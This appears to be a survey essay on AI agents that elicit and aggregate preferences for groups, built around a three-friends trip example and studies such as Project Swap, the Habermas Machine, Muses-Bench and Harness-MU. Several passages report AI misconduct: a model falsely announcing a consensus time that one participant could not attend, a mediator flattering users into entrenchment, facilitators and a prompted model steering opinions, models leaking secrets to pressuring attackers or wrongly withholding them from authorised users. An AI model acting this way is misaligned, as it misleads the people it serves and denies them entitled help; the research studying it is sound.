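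*Towards LLM-Enhanced Group Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that informal groups, such as friends planning a weekend, may not want to fill in ratings, and suggests collecting preferences from free conversation or lists of pros and cons instead. This is more pleasant for the users, but the agent then has the difficult job of interpreting what they say. It has to turn Chloe's "I don't mind too much" into a number before it can calculate the Nash product, and it can record a 4 where she would have given a 1.

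### Choosing the next question

The standard method starts with a guess about what a user wants and how unsure the agent is of that guess. Suppose the agent thinks there is a one-in-four chance that City is worth 1 to Chloe and a three-in-four chance that it is worth 5. The average is 4, so if the agent asked nothing, it would choose City, with an expected product of 360.

Before asking a question, the agent works out what it would do after each possible answer. If it learns that City is worth 5 to Chloe, it keeps City. If it learns that City is worth 1, it switches to Coast and raises the product from 90 to 216. The question therefore has a one-in-four chance of gaining 126, which makes it worth 31.5 on average, or almost 9% of 360. In general, if $W(a)$ is the group's score for plan $a$, the value of a question is

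$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[W(a)\mid \text{answer}\big]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[W(a)\big]$$

The first term is the expected score if the agent hears the answer and then picks the best plan. The second is the expected score if it picks a plan now. The difference is zero unless some answer would change the plan.

An agent should therefore not always ask about whatever it knows least about. It may have no idea how much Chloe likes Park, but asking her is pointless because even a 10 would bring Park's product to only 40. Asking Ana about City is nearly as pointless, because her utility for it would have to be below 6 for Coast to overtake it, and she has already called City her favourite.

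The value of a question also depends on the rule the agent uses. Under the sum rule, correcting Chloe's number for City from 4 to 1 lowers City's total from 23 to 20, which still beats Coast's 19. Under the worst-off rule, the agent picks Lake with either number. Asking Chloe about City therefore changes the agent's choice only under the Nash product, so an agent that hasn't settled on a rule can't tell which questions to ask.

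The wording of the question has to suit the rule too. With the other numbers fixed, City has a higher product than Coast only if Chloe's utility for City is above 2.4, so the agent needs to know how strongly she prefers one trip to the other. Asking whether she would refuse any trip doesn't help, because she would accept all of them. Asking whether she prefers the city or the coast isn't enough, because she could prefer the coast and still value the city at 3. An exact question would ask her to choose between the city for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of the coast and a 40% chance of staying home. She would take the gamble, which is worth 2.4 to her, and the agent would switch to Coast. A more natural question to ask a friend is "Would you look forward to the city, or would you only be coming for our sake?", which gets at roughly the same thing.

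After each answer, the agent updates its beliefs and repeats the calculation. It stops when no remaining question would help enough to justify the extra time, the strain on the user's patience, or the risk that someone else books a suitable hotel room in the meantime.

This stopping rule can end the conversation too early if the agent looks only one question ahead. Suppose the agent now has the correct table and favours Coast, with a product of 216, but suspects that Ana and Ben might like the lake more than it thinks. If Ana's utility for Lake is 7 instead of 6, Lake's product rises from 150 to 175. If Ben's is 7 instead of 5, it rises to 210. Neither answer alone would change the plan, so the agent asks nothing. But if both are true, Lake's product is 245 and the agent has picked the wrong trip. This is especially likely with groups, because a plan's score depends on several people at once.

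One remedy is to plan whole sequences of questions by treating the conversation as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a standard model of decisions made in stages when some facts are hidden. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of questions.

Another approach, *minimax regret*, doesn't use probabilities. Suppose the agent knows only that City is worth between 1 and 7 to Chloe. If it picks City, the worst case is that she values City at 1, and the product is 126 lower than it could have been. If it picks Coast, the worst case is that she values City at 7, and the product is 414 lower. The agent provisionally chooses City because its worst-case loss is smaller, then asks questions to reduce that loss until it is small enough. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* draws on both older approaches.

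Neither approach determines how much weight to give the burden of answering a question. A minute of Chloe's time and a product of three people's utilities have no common unit, so a designer has to decide how much utility a minute is worth or cap the number of questions. People also differ in how much questioning they will put up with. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) uses a list of such differences to train and test agents. One kind of user dislikes all questions, another answers only at the beginning, another only picks from options labelled A, B and C, and another wants at least three questions. For the last kind, the training reward falls by one for each questioning turn short of three, and turns beyond three don't raise it.

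When one user dislikes answering questions, the whole group can end up worse off. If Ben refuses to answer any, the agent has to guess his column, and a bad guess can lead it to choose the wrong trip for Ana and Chloe too. The method can also ask some users far more questions than others. In the trip example, nearly all the useful questions are for Chloe because her tastes differ most from the others', so she gets more of the agent's attention but also has to do more of the work.

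### Language models as interviewers

Older elicitation systems generally chose from questions that a designer had prepared. Li, Tamkin, Goodman and Andreas (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, let a model write its own questions. The model could ask open-ended questions or invent examples for the user to judge. They tested this on recommending content, making moral judgements and deciding which email addresses are valid. Users' answers were often more informative than instructions they wrote or examples they labelled, and users reported that answering took less effort.

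Users also said the questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of. This is mostly good, since Chloe may not realise she minds crowds until somebody asks. But it also means the questions partly shape the preferences they are supposed to measure. If one agent asked her about crowds and another asked about restaurants, they could end up with different numbers for City, and both numbers could accurately reflect what she thought by the end.

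Writing a sensible question and judging whether its answer matters are separate skills. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) draws on earlier research into the second skill, including a method that ranks clarifying questions by their *expected value of perfect information*. The same calculation gave 31.5 for the question to Chloe, assuming she answers exactly and truthfully. A language model could propose questions while a separate program estimates how often the answers would change the plan.

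Researchers often test how well an agent asks questions by using *simulated users*, language models that play users from hidden lists of preferences. In *GroupTravelBench* (2026), one agent plans a trip for several simulated users, who speak only when the agent addresses them by name or when a plan violates one of their strong preferences. This rule prevents a passive agent from succeeding just because its users are talkative. It also makes silence much more informative than it is in real life. If a simulated Chloe stays quiet after the agent proposes the city, the agent can infer that she has no strong objection, but the real Chloe might have one and stay quiet because she doesn't want to spoil the weekend.

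### Five minutes of conversation in Project Swap

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how much an agent learns about a real person from a short conversation. Employees in six of the company's offices each brought in a book to give away. Each had a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read, then sent an agent running on Claude to an open trading floor, where it negotiated trades with other people's agents. The aim was for everyone to take home a summer read they would enjoy.

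The participants also ranked ten books by interest, so the researchers could judge how well each agent represented its user. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking agreed with its user's on 61% of book pairs, which Anthropic considers surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

An accuracy of 61% is also not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Ten books make 45 pairs, so a typical agent got 27 or 28 right, compared with 22 or 23 for guessing. Kendall's tau is a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. If there are no ties, it equals the share of right pairs minus the share of wrong ones, which here is 0.61 − 0.39 = 0.22.

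With a tau of 0.22, an agent that could pick freely from the ten books would gain roughly a third as much over a random pick as one with perfect knowledge. This assumes that the agent's estimates and the user's true utilities follow a bivariate normal distribution (two bell curves with a simple linear link), in which case a tau of 0.22 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of $\sin(0.22\,\pi/2) \approx 0.34$.

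The figure may make the agents look worse than they were. People might rank the same ten books slightly differently a week later, so no agent could reliably reach 100%. It also counts all mistakes equally, though confusing two books that the user likes almost equally matters very little. But even a perfect ranking wouldn't have shown how strong the preferences were, which is what the agent in the trip example got wrong.

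Once the trading started, the agents did well. Anthropic attributes the market's shortfall mostly to the agents' missing information about their users, and less to how they traded. Better trading can't make up for such gaps. In the trip example, if Chloe's delegate mistakenly values City at 4 for her, it can negotiate flawlessly with Ana's and Ben's delegates and still agree to the wrong weekend.

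The researchers then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. This is consistent with the finding about missing information, because the reruns compared only models and instructions, and even a better negotiator has to know what its user wants.

A joint plan makes the information problem worse. In a book market, an agent that misreads its user mainly affects that user, who gets a book they don't enjoy. When three friends take one trip, an error about any of them can change the outcome for all. Even finding a dominated plan requires the agent to get everyone's preference right. If it had a 61% chance of ordering two trips correctly for each friend, and its errors were independent, it would get all three right only 23% of the time. The real figure is probably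 higher for preferences as clear as Coast over Park, which should be easier to predict than preferences between an average pair of books.

A short interview can miss facts about a user's situation as well as their tastes. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an earlier market experiment with interviews of under ten minutes, an agent bought its user the exact snowboard he already owned. The agent had judged his taste perfectly, but one question about what he already had would have helped more than several about winter sports.

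### Asking in private or in front of everyone

With several users, the agent also has to decide who else sees the question. Suppose it asks in the group chat where everyone wants to go. Ana replies first with "City!", Ben agrees, and Chloe writes that it sounds good. The agent can't tell from her message whether she has changed her mind, is giving in, or wants to avoid an argument in front of her friends.

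Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, studied this pressure by asking people to match the lengths of lines after several actors had confidently given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the actors in about a third of their answers, and far less often when they could write their answers privately. Those questions had an obvious right answer, but nobody else can check what Chloe says about her own tastes, so conforming is easier for her and harder for an agent to detect.

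Whether the agent asks in private or in the group can greatly affect what it learns. Suppose it believes there is a one-in-four chance that City is worth 1 to Chloe and a three-in-four chance that it is worth 5. It asks whether she would be happy to go to the city. If she values it at 1, she says "not really" 90% of the time in private but only 40% in the group. If she values it at 5, she says "not really" 10% of the time in either setting, perhaps because she is in a bad mood. These percentages are invented to illustrate the calculation.

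| How the agent asks | City's expected product if Chloe says "not really" | Plan after that answer | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| With perfectly accurate answers | 90 | Coast | 31.5 |
| In private | 180 | Coast | 10.8 |
| In the group chat | 244 | City | 0 |

If Chloe answers "not really" in private, the probability that City is worth 1 to her rises from 25% to 75%, which is enough to change the plan. In the group chat, the same answer raises it only to 57%, and City's expected product stays above Coast's 216. The agent also keeps City if she says she would be happy to go, so asking in the group chat has no value because no answer changes the plan. An agent that understands this would ask in private rather than take a public "sounds good" at face value and become more confident in its mistake.

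Private questions have drawbacks too. The agent may have to withhold its main reason for choosing the coast, and Ana and Ben may wonder what it has been telling Chloe. People can also exaggerate more easily when their friends can't hear them, as discussed in a later section.

The friends also lose the chance to learn from one another. Ben may have been to the lake in March and found everything closed. If he tells only the agent, Ana and Chloe will keep rating the trip without knowing this. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, found that even groups that do talk tend to discuss what everyone already knows and neglect facts that only one member has. An agent could help by asking the right person in front of the others.

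*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) gives some support for working with the whole group. It compares human groups choosing among candidates with no facilitation, with individual-level facilitation by a language model, and with group-level facilitation by a language model. The group-level facilitator was best at bringing out information about the correct candidate. In half of its groups, two or three participants had access to all the attributes that made this candidate exceptional. Its advantage over individual-level facilitation is less clear in the conversations, where the two conditions didn't differ reliably in how often people sent any of five kinds of message.

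That task had a correct candidate, so every fact someone shared moved the group closer to the right answer. The friends' problem involves both facts, such as whether the lake is open in March, and tastes, such as whether Chloe enjoys crowds. Facts are better shared in the group chat, where others can use and correct them, while tastes are safer kept private, at least until everyone has answered without being influenced by the others.

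An agent could therefore ask each friend privately for their preferences, present the options and relevant facts to the group, let them talk, and then check privately whether anyone's view has changed. This resembles the nominal group technique, in which people in a meeting write down ideas silently before discussing them and voting. Asking privately first would prevent the first speaker from setting everyone's answer. It would also give people who say little a turn. *Towards LLM-Enhanced Group Recommender Systems* proposes another way to do this, which is to have language models detect disengaged members and draw them in. Two rounds of private messages would be excessive for a lunch order, but they make more sense for a weekend that costs each friend several hundred euros.

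The second private answer can be hard to interpret. Suppose Chloe's number for City rises from 1 to 4 after the discussion. If Ben told her about a quiet neighbourhood with a good bathhouse, she has learned something, and the agent should use the 4. If she says she doesn't want to be difficult, the 1 is probably the better measure of how much she would enjoy the weekend there.

A third possibility is that Chloe would enjoy the city more because Ana and Ben would be so happy there. That is a real preference, but using it gives Ana's and Ben's tastes extra influence, because they affect Chloe's scores as well as their own. Under the Nash product, this is enough to change the group's choice from Coast to City. The agent can ask Chloe separately how much she would enjoy the trip herself and how willing she is to go for the others' sake. It then has to decide whether to treat her generosity as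 a reason to choose the city or as a concession that the others should make up for next time.

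## One agent resolving conflicts between users

A shared agent that knows roughly what Ana, Ben and Chloe want still has to get them to agree on one trip. It first has to notice that the friends disagree. It can then look for a plan that nobody objects to, trade one decision against another, ask somebody to give way, split the group for part of the weekend, or apply a fixed rule such as a vote.

Models can fail at that first step. In one example from Yang and colleagues' scheduling test, Llama-3-70B proposed Wednesday at 10:30 to a group of six. Rupert replied that he could only do 11:00 or 14:00, and Oliver offered 11:00 or 13:00, so both could do 11:00. The model instead announced a consensus on 10:30, thanked Oliver for being flexible and assured Rupert that the time worked for him too.

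An agent can also see a conflict where there is none. Ana asks for the city and Chloe doesn't want to go there. But if Ana mainly wants good restaurants and Chloe mainly wants to avoid crowds, a small town with good food might suit them both. The agent learns this only if it asks for their reasons as well as their choices.

Looking for a plan that nobody objects to works well for meetings, because most people don't care much which of their free hours they give up. It is less helpful for choosing the trip. If objecting means preferring to stay home, nobody objects to any of the four options, including Park.

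If the agent asks somebody to give way, it has to choose whom. Moving from City to Coast lowers Ana's utility by 1 and Ben's by 3 and raises Chloe's by 3, so the agent should ask Ana and Ben. But Chloe is easier to persuade, because she tends to say "sounds good" to avoid an argument. An agent that aims for quick agreement will press whoever resists least, even if that person has the most to lose. Yang and colleagues suspect that models without an explicit rule for settling conflicts may favour assertive wording, which would also hurt Chloe.

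GroupTravelBench also allows splitting the group, which suits decisions that don't have to bind everyone. Ana and Ben can go to a concert while Chloe reads on the beach, but all three need to sleep in the same town to have the weekend together that they wanted.

Fixed rules are quick, but a rule that sounds fair can produce a poor result. Suppose the friends take three trips and their tastes stay the same.

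| Rule | Trips | Ana's total | Ben's total | Chloe's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote each time | City, City, City | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| Each friend chooses once | City, City, Lake | 26 | 23 | 7 |
| Same compromise each time | Coast, Coast, Coast | 27 | 18 | 12 |

Taking turns is better for Chloe than voting, but both she and Ana would do better if they went to the coast every time. Taking turns works best when each person's favourite is far better for them than any compromise, and here the coast is a good compromise.

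### Trading across issues

Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about the dates and the hotel. Getting her dates is worth 8 to Ana and getting her hotel is worth 2. For Ben, getting his dates is worth 2 and getting his hotel is worth 8. If they meet halfway on both, each gets half of 8 plus half of 2, which is 5. If Ana chooses the dates and Ben chooses the hotel, each gets 8.

Ana and Ben both gain, so the halfway plan is dominated, and the agent can reject it without a rule for weighing Ana's interests against Ben's. But the agent needs to know how much each issue matters to each person. If it has asked only for preferred dates and a preferred hotel, it will find two disagreements and may choose a halfway compromise on both.

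One way to get this information is to give everyone the same number of points to divide among the issues. A United States Institute of Peace (USIP) publication describes Steven Brams's "adjusted winner" method, which does this. Each issue first goes to whoever put more points on it, and then the person who is ahead gives up part of an issue until both have the same total. If Ben values the dates at 4 and the hotel at 6, the simple trade gives Ana 8 and Ben 6. Moving the dates a sixth of the way towards Ben's then gives them 6.67 each.

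This assumes that moving a sixth of the way toward someone's preference gives them a sixth of the value, which is false if Ana wants those dates because of a concert. It also assumes that the issues are independent. If Ben's hotel is full on Ana's dates, they can't trade the choice of dates for the choice of hotel.

The users have nothing to trade if they are only choosing among City, Coast and Lake, but the agent can create a trade by adding other decisions. Ben loses 3 by going to the coast instead of the city, so if choosing the dates is worth 3 to him and matters little to the others, the group can go to the coast and let him choose the dates.

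People find it harder to trade concessions if talking to the agent makes them care more about every issue. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) describes an AI mediator that prepares one person at a time for a negotiation. In the study, 38 students imagined a dispute with two flatmates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked to the AI for 8 to 10 minutes, and 18 talked to a professional human mediator. The AI estimated the students' preferences and attitudes more accurately than the human mediators did, with a typical error of 0.61 against 0.95.

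But 36.6% of the AI's messages contained affirming content, compared with 18.9% of the human mediators' messages. On a five-point scale, students rated the three issues 0.20 points more important after talking to the AI and 0.36 points less important after talking to a human. Bergen and Kraus read this as a sign of entrenchment. If Ana comes to value her hotel at 8, the same as her dates, she gets 8 whether she trades or meets halfway on both, so she no longer has a reason to trade.

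The samples were small, and something other than the affirmation may have caused the difference. The flatmates were fictional and no negotiation followed, so the experiment can't show whether the AI's better estimates would have led to better agreements. After Bergen and Kraus told the model to validate less and to challenge vague answers, the affirmation rate fell to 16.8%.

### Working from one draft

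When several people each write their own plan, they tend to defend it. In the *single-text* or *one-text* method, a mediator avoids this by writing one draft that belongs to none of them. Roger Fisher developed the method, and US President Jimmy Carter used it at Camp David in 1978 to broker peace between Egypt and Israel, as Simmons recounts in *A History of Roger Fisher’s Single Negotiating Text*.

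The mediator shows the parties a draft and asks what is wrong with it, rather than having them edit it or write rival drafts. According to *Overview of the One-Text Procedure*, this takes advantage of people's willingness to criticise, and their criticisms expose their underlying interests. The mediator keeps revising the draft and asking for criticism until no further improvement seems possible. *Try the One Text Procedure when negotiating* (2012) explains that the parties say yes or no to the draft only at that point.

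For the trip, the agent might start by suggesting two nights in the city. Chloe says it is crowded and expensive. The agent switches to the coast, and Ana complains that there will be nothing to do in the evenings. In the third draft, the agent proposes a harbour town with a music festival and a cheap flat ten minutes from the centre. It reaches this plan without Chloe having to argue for the lake or Ana having to announce that she is giving up the city.

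A language model is well suited to this work because redrafting takes very little compute. The final yes-or-no vote protects the friends only from plans that are worse than staying home, so the quality of the result depends on the drafts that come before it. If the agent stopped at its first draft and Chloe believed that it was the best plan available, she would say yes to the city, which is worth 1 to her.

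### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI version of this process is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It drafts statements for small groups who disagree on political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI mediation system. Each participant writes a short opinion, and a language model turns these opinions into a set of candidate group statements, for example 32. A second model, trained on people's rankings of earlier statements, predicts how each participant would rank the candidates. A voting procedure combines the predicted rankings, and the top statements go to the group. The participants choose one and criticise it, and the system produces revised statements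 in the same way.

Unlike a human drafter, the machine runs a simulated election before anyone sees a draft. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that this election contributed most to the participants' approval.

The study's 5,734 participants preferred the machine's statements to those of people acting as mediators, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The margin was modest. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share who preferred the AI statements at just over 56%. The machine took seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes, and groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, and the revised ones gave the minority somewhat more weight.

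This success is hard to carry over to the trip, because a booking can't acknowledge everyone's view the way a statement can. In a political statement, the drafting model can add a sentence that meets a minority's concern, so the majority's choice may already include a concession. The machine can combine rankings by the Schulze method, which selects the option that beats every other in one-to-one majority votes, if there is one. Among the friends' trips, that option is City, so Chloe would go to her least favourite place even if the machine predicted all three rankings perfectly.

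Critics have also questioned whether consensus is the right aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe (2025), who argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. It also cites Palomo Hernández (2025), who argues that the training data, the optimisation target and the voting procedure each reflect a view of what deliberation is for. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues accept part of this last point. Participants never talk to one another, which lets them be frank but gives them little chance to build trust. Losing that chance matters more for friends about to share a flat than for strangers discussing the voting age.

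Later work has mostly looked at larger groups. Tessler and colleagues propose dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then repeating the process with groups of tables. They have not shown that this works, and they warn that seeking approval from very large groups could produce short, bland statements. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that the remaining limit is human attention, since people still have to read, write and return to the discussion, and proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them.

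### Whether the drafter steers the result

A mediator who writes the drafts has a lot of power. If the agent's first draft is a weekend in the city, the friends may spend their effort on finding a quieter hotel there and never discuss the lake. The first draft can determine the outcome even if each revision responds fairly to what the friends said.

An AI can steer a group without writing a plan itself. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked groups of three to divide real donations, totalling $7,200, among charities. In the larger of two experiments, 675 people discussed the split for five minutes at a time, with or without an AI facilitator (a mediator that manages the conversation). One version of the facilitator mainly summarised the discussion, and the other stepped in when it detected problems such as agreement without reasons.

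Neither version significantly increased agreement, which was already high. But compared with unassisted groups, the share going to the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower with the second version and 3.8 points lower with the summariser. Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues think the facilitators made unusual proposals more prominent by repeating them. Participants still preferred having a facilitator.

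The analysis of individual charities was exploratory and had no correct split to compare the results with. The facilitators may have drawn attention to good arguments that other groups missed. Still, they changed where the money went, though nobody had asked them to favour or oppose any charity. An agent planning the trip could similarly influence the group's choice by starting every summary with Ana's proposal.

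The company that runs the agent can also bias it, deliberately or not. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) examines a feature on the social network X that uses the model Grok to explain posts. The explanations of posts about abortion leaned pro-life, and the researchers traced this to one part of the prompt X gave the model.

Defenders of AI mediation can reply that human mediators steer participants too. They can also cite Tessler and colleagues, who looked for a link between bias in the Habermas Machine's statements and changes in participants' beliefs and found none. Participants also rated the machine's statements as less biased than those of human mediators, but this is weaker evidence because people can fail to notice that a mediator is influencing them.

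Their main answer is to separate drafting statements from choosing between them. In the Habermas Machine, a known voting procedure selects the statement, so outsiders can inspect that step and change it. They also suggest showing participants the machine's predictions of their preferences, so that Chloe could correct a prediction that she would enjoy the city.

This helps only with choosing among existing drafts. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the original system did nothing to make its drafts representative beyond removing exact duplicates. If none of the drafts includes the lake, a fair election can't select it. For a trip, the agent could start with several quite different drafts and tell the friends which options it left out. A developer could also rerun the conversation with the friends' messages in a different order to see whether the destination changes.

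### A facilitator that learns when to stay quiet

Another way to limit steering is to have the agent say less. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) presents a facilitator for three kinds of task. In the first, three people discuss a policy question without having to agree. In the second, they form a team and divide real money under rules that give them unequal bargaining power. In the third, they must all agree on a charity.

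The researchers first wrote an expert prompt for each task and used these to run 432 conversations among 144 groups. They then had a language model read the transcripts, survey answers and results, and write a playbook of general rules from scratch. A second model compared what the facilitator would do under each new version of the playbook with what it would do under the previous one. The first model used these verdicts to keep, change or delete individual rules. Only the facilitator's written instructions changed, while its model stayed the same.

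The final playbook has 53 rules. Many specify when to do something the expert prompts had already recommended. For instance, the facilitator stays silent while people are exchanging messages quickly or after one participant has asked another a question. Other rules require it to ask one person one question at a time and to avoid suggesting numbers that the group might latch on to.

The judging model rated the playbook's choice better than the expert prompt's 61.4% of the time, counting ties as half, on 736 decision points from conversations the system had not learned from. Liu and colleagues then tried the playbook with 154 new groups, who held 462 conversations.

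| Result | Expert prompts | Learned playbook |
|---|---|---|
| Friction and anger (1 to 5) | 1.60 | 1.42 |
| Comfort in speaking (1 to 5) | 4.63 | 4.69 |
| Unanimous choice of charity | 88.2% | 83.8% |
| Valid agreement on dividing the money | 84.6% | 76.8% |
| Facilitator's words per conversation | 202.7 | 143.8 |

People reported less friction and very slightly more comfort, and the facilitator used 29% fewer words. Both agreement rates fell, but not by statistically significant amounts. With samples of this size, the true change in valid money agreements could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 17 points to a small rise, so the experiment doesn't establish that the playbook is as good at producing agreements.

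The two sets of groups were also in separate studies, and the second set had lower expectations of AI facilitators from the start. Neither study included groups without a facilitator, so the results can't show whether a facilitator that stayed silent throughout would have worked as well.

Liu and colleagues note that a facilitator using the playbook sometimes accepts quick agreement where the judging model would have asked further questions. If Ana and Ben choose the city within a minute and Chloe says "sounds good", a facilitator that avoids disturbing a productive conversation may not ask her anything further.

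### When the agent applies a given rule

When a group can't agree, or an organisation has already decided whose wishes come first, the agent has to apply a rule correctly. Yang and colleagues test this with Muses-Bench, a benchmark they released in April 2026. Its latest version covers 26 models and three scenarios.

In the first scenario, two to ten colleagues send the model instructions, some of which conflict. For example, a chief executive may order a halt to new model development while an engineer asks to continue it. The model has to choose which requests to accept and, in a separate test, carry out the valid ones. In the second, the model holds confidential information, such as a salary database. It has to give this to authorised users and refuse the others, some of whom claim permissions they don't have or apply pressure. In the third, it has to find a meeting time that works for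 everyone required to attend. Another language model plays the users in the second and third scenarios.

The table gives scores out of 100 for four of the strongest models and one older, smaller one.

| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Keeping secrets | Serving authorised users | Scheduling meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
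| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

Scheduling meetings is the hardest task for the leading models. Even GLM-5.3, which has the best score of the 26 models, fails one time in five. Its success rate is 85.2% when everyone states their availability at the start and 75.0% when it has to ask. Having a single organiser speak for everyone makes an even bigger difference, raising GPT-5.2's success rate from 63.0% to 94.4%. The absolute scores depend partly on which model plays the users, since switching to a weaker one lowered success by 3 to 28 points.

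The secrecy scores mean little without the scores for sharing information with people who are entitled to it. GPT-5.6 Sol reveals almost nothing to unauthorized users, but it also wrongly withholds information from about 40% of authorized ones. Secrecy tends to weaken as a conversation goes on. Claude Sonnet 5's score, for example, falls from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth.

Having other users in the conversation also makes some models reveal more and others less. Claude Sonnet 4.5's secrecy score fell by about 20 points over a conversation with several users, and by about 7 when it faced the same attacker alone. GPT-5.2 never leaked with other users present but leaked in 32% of the conversations in which it was alone with the attacker. Testing an agent with one user at a time therefore doesn't show how well it will keep a secret in a group.

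Yang and colleagues describe the benchmark as testing "compliance with explicit multi-principal policies, not general preference aggregation". In the first scenario, the chief executive's order takes priority however much the engineer's project matters, so a model that weighed the two would lose marks. Scheduling is closer to the friends' problem because everyone counts equally, but a meeting succeeds if the required people can attend, even if another time would have suited them all better. A model could therefore score 100 in every scenario and still choose the city for the friends.

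Models can have trouble following even simple rules when other cues conflict with them. In one variant, Yang and colleagues gave the most authority to the person with the most junior job title and told the models to ignore titles. Three of the four models did about as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, which suggests it was partly relying on seniority.

### Moving the rule outside the model

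In *Harness-MU*, Fan, Nie and Dai (2026) try to solve these problems with software around the model. Ordinary code first records what each user may see. A language model called the Mediator then writes guidance on how to treat each user. Separate copies of the model write the replies, each seeing only one user's conversation. Finally, code checks each reply and replaces it with a standard refusal if it contains a secret that its recipient may not see.

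The Mediator resolves conflicts by seniority rather than by looking for terms that everyone would accept. Its prompt sets a fixed order of authority, which the Mediator must not change. It always follows the most senior user's preferences, and follows the other users' preferences where they are compatible with those. In the prompt's example, a senior user wants a text to end with "Yours sincerely", one junior user wants "Best regards" and another wants at least three bullet points. The text ends with "Yours sincerely" and includes the bullet points.

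Fan and colleagues compared Harness-MU with a single agent on two Muses-Bench scenarios, using the same four models for both. Each table cell lists the single agent's score first, then Harness-MU's.

| Model | Keeping secrets | Serving authorised users | Following the top users' instructions in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.6 → 100 | 59.7 → 98.9 | 87.0 → 97.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 100 → 100 | 71.5 → 99.2 | 85.1 → 95.8 |
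| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0 → 100 | 69.7 → 99.1 | 58.1 → 92.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 99.5 → 100 | 25.7 → 58.9 | 30.9 → 78.1 |

The perfect secrecy scores follow from the design. The code searches replies for listed words and codes, and Fan and colleagues count a leak only when one of them appears. A paraphrase would pass both checks. That may be acceptable for passwords, but if Chloe has said in confidence that she is short of money, the agent could still reveal it by saying "Chloe would be happier somewhere cheaper".

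In the conflict tests, the code also checks whether replies follow the instructions and sends failures back for correction, but this adds only 3 to 7 points. Most of the improvement appeared in the first replies, after the Mediator had worked out the priorities and a separate copy of the model had handled each user. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that models struggle to keep track of several people separately. The system uses many more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) than the single agent, but in the secrecy tests with DeepSeek it finished 11% sooner because the copies work in parallel.

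Junior users gain much less. In the conflict tests, the average score per user was only 14% to 18% with Harness-MU, slightly better than the single agent's 8% to 16%. Fan and colleagues attribute the low scores to the need to reject many lower-authority requests.

Writing a separate reply to each person works when each wants a different document or answer, but it doesn't produce a joint plan. Fan and colleagues did not test the meeting scenario, the only one of the three in which all the users have to settle on the same result.

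## Separate agents, each acting for its own user

A shared agent can spot a bad combination of requests because it receives all of them. When three friends each have their own agent, no agent receives every request, so three individually sensible decisions can produce a bad plan.

### Three bookings from one budget

Suppose the friends put 90 into a shared pot for activities and leave the bookings to their delegates. Each delegate finds an outing that costs 40 and is worth 10 to its user, and a shorter version that costs 30 and is worth 8. Anything cheaper is worth nothing. All three delegates check the pot, see 90 and commit 40 each.

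The pot covers only two of these bookings, so whoever books last finds 10 left and gets nothing. Total utility is 20 and the Nash product is 0. A shared agent would have bought three short outings, for a total utility of 24 and a Nash product of 512.

Each delegate acted sensibly on what it knew, since 40 is less than half of 90. If they had shared their plans and waited for replies before booking, they would have noticed the clash, but each would still have had an incentive to take too much. Suppose the booking order is random, and a delegate that wants the long outing settles for the short one if that is all the pot can cover. If all three try for 40, each user gets 6.67 on average. If all three try for 30, each gets 8. If only Ana's delegate tries for 40, she gets 9.33 on average, but two times out of three either Ben or Chloe gets nothing.

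Trying for 40 is better for a delegate's own user whatever the other two do, which makes this a version of the prisoner's dilemma. One delegate's restraint doesn't solve it, because if Ana's delegate takes 30 and Ben's then takes 40, Chloe's has only 20 left. The delegates need a way to bind one another, such as a payment system that releases no money until all three accept the same split.

Delegates that run on the same model may clash more often than people would, because they tend to make the same choices at the same time. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, 18 of 30 agents that started work together gave their branch of the code the same name. In another, agents that could coordinate only through a shared job queue flooded it with automated requests. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

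Dividing information among agents leads to worse decisions even when they all want the same thing. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, such as two job candidates, after distributing the facts so that those everyone knew favoured the worse option. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Coding agents with a common goal also do much worse together than one agent with the same total workload, according to *CooperBench* (2026). Agents acting for separate users are therefore at a disadvantage even when those users agree.

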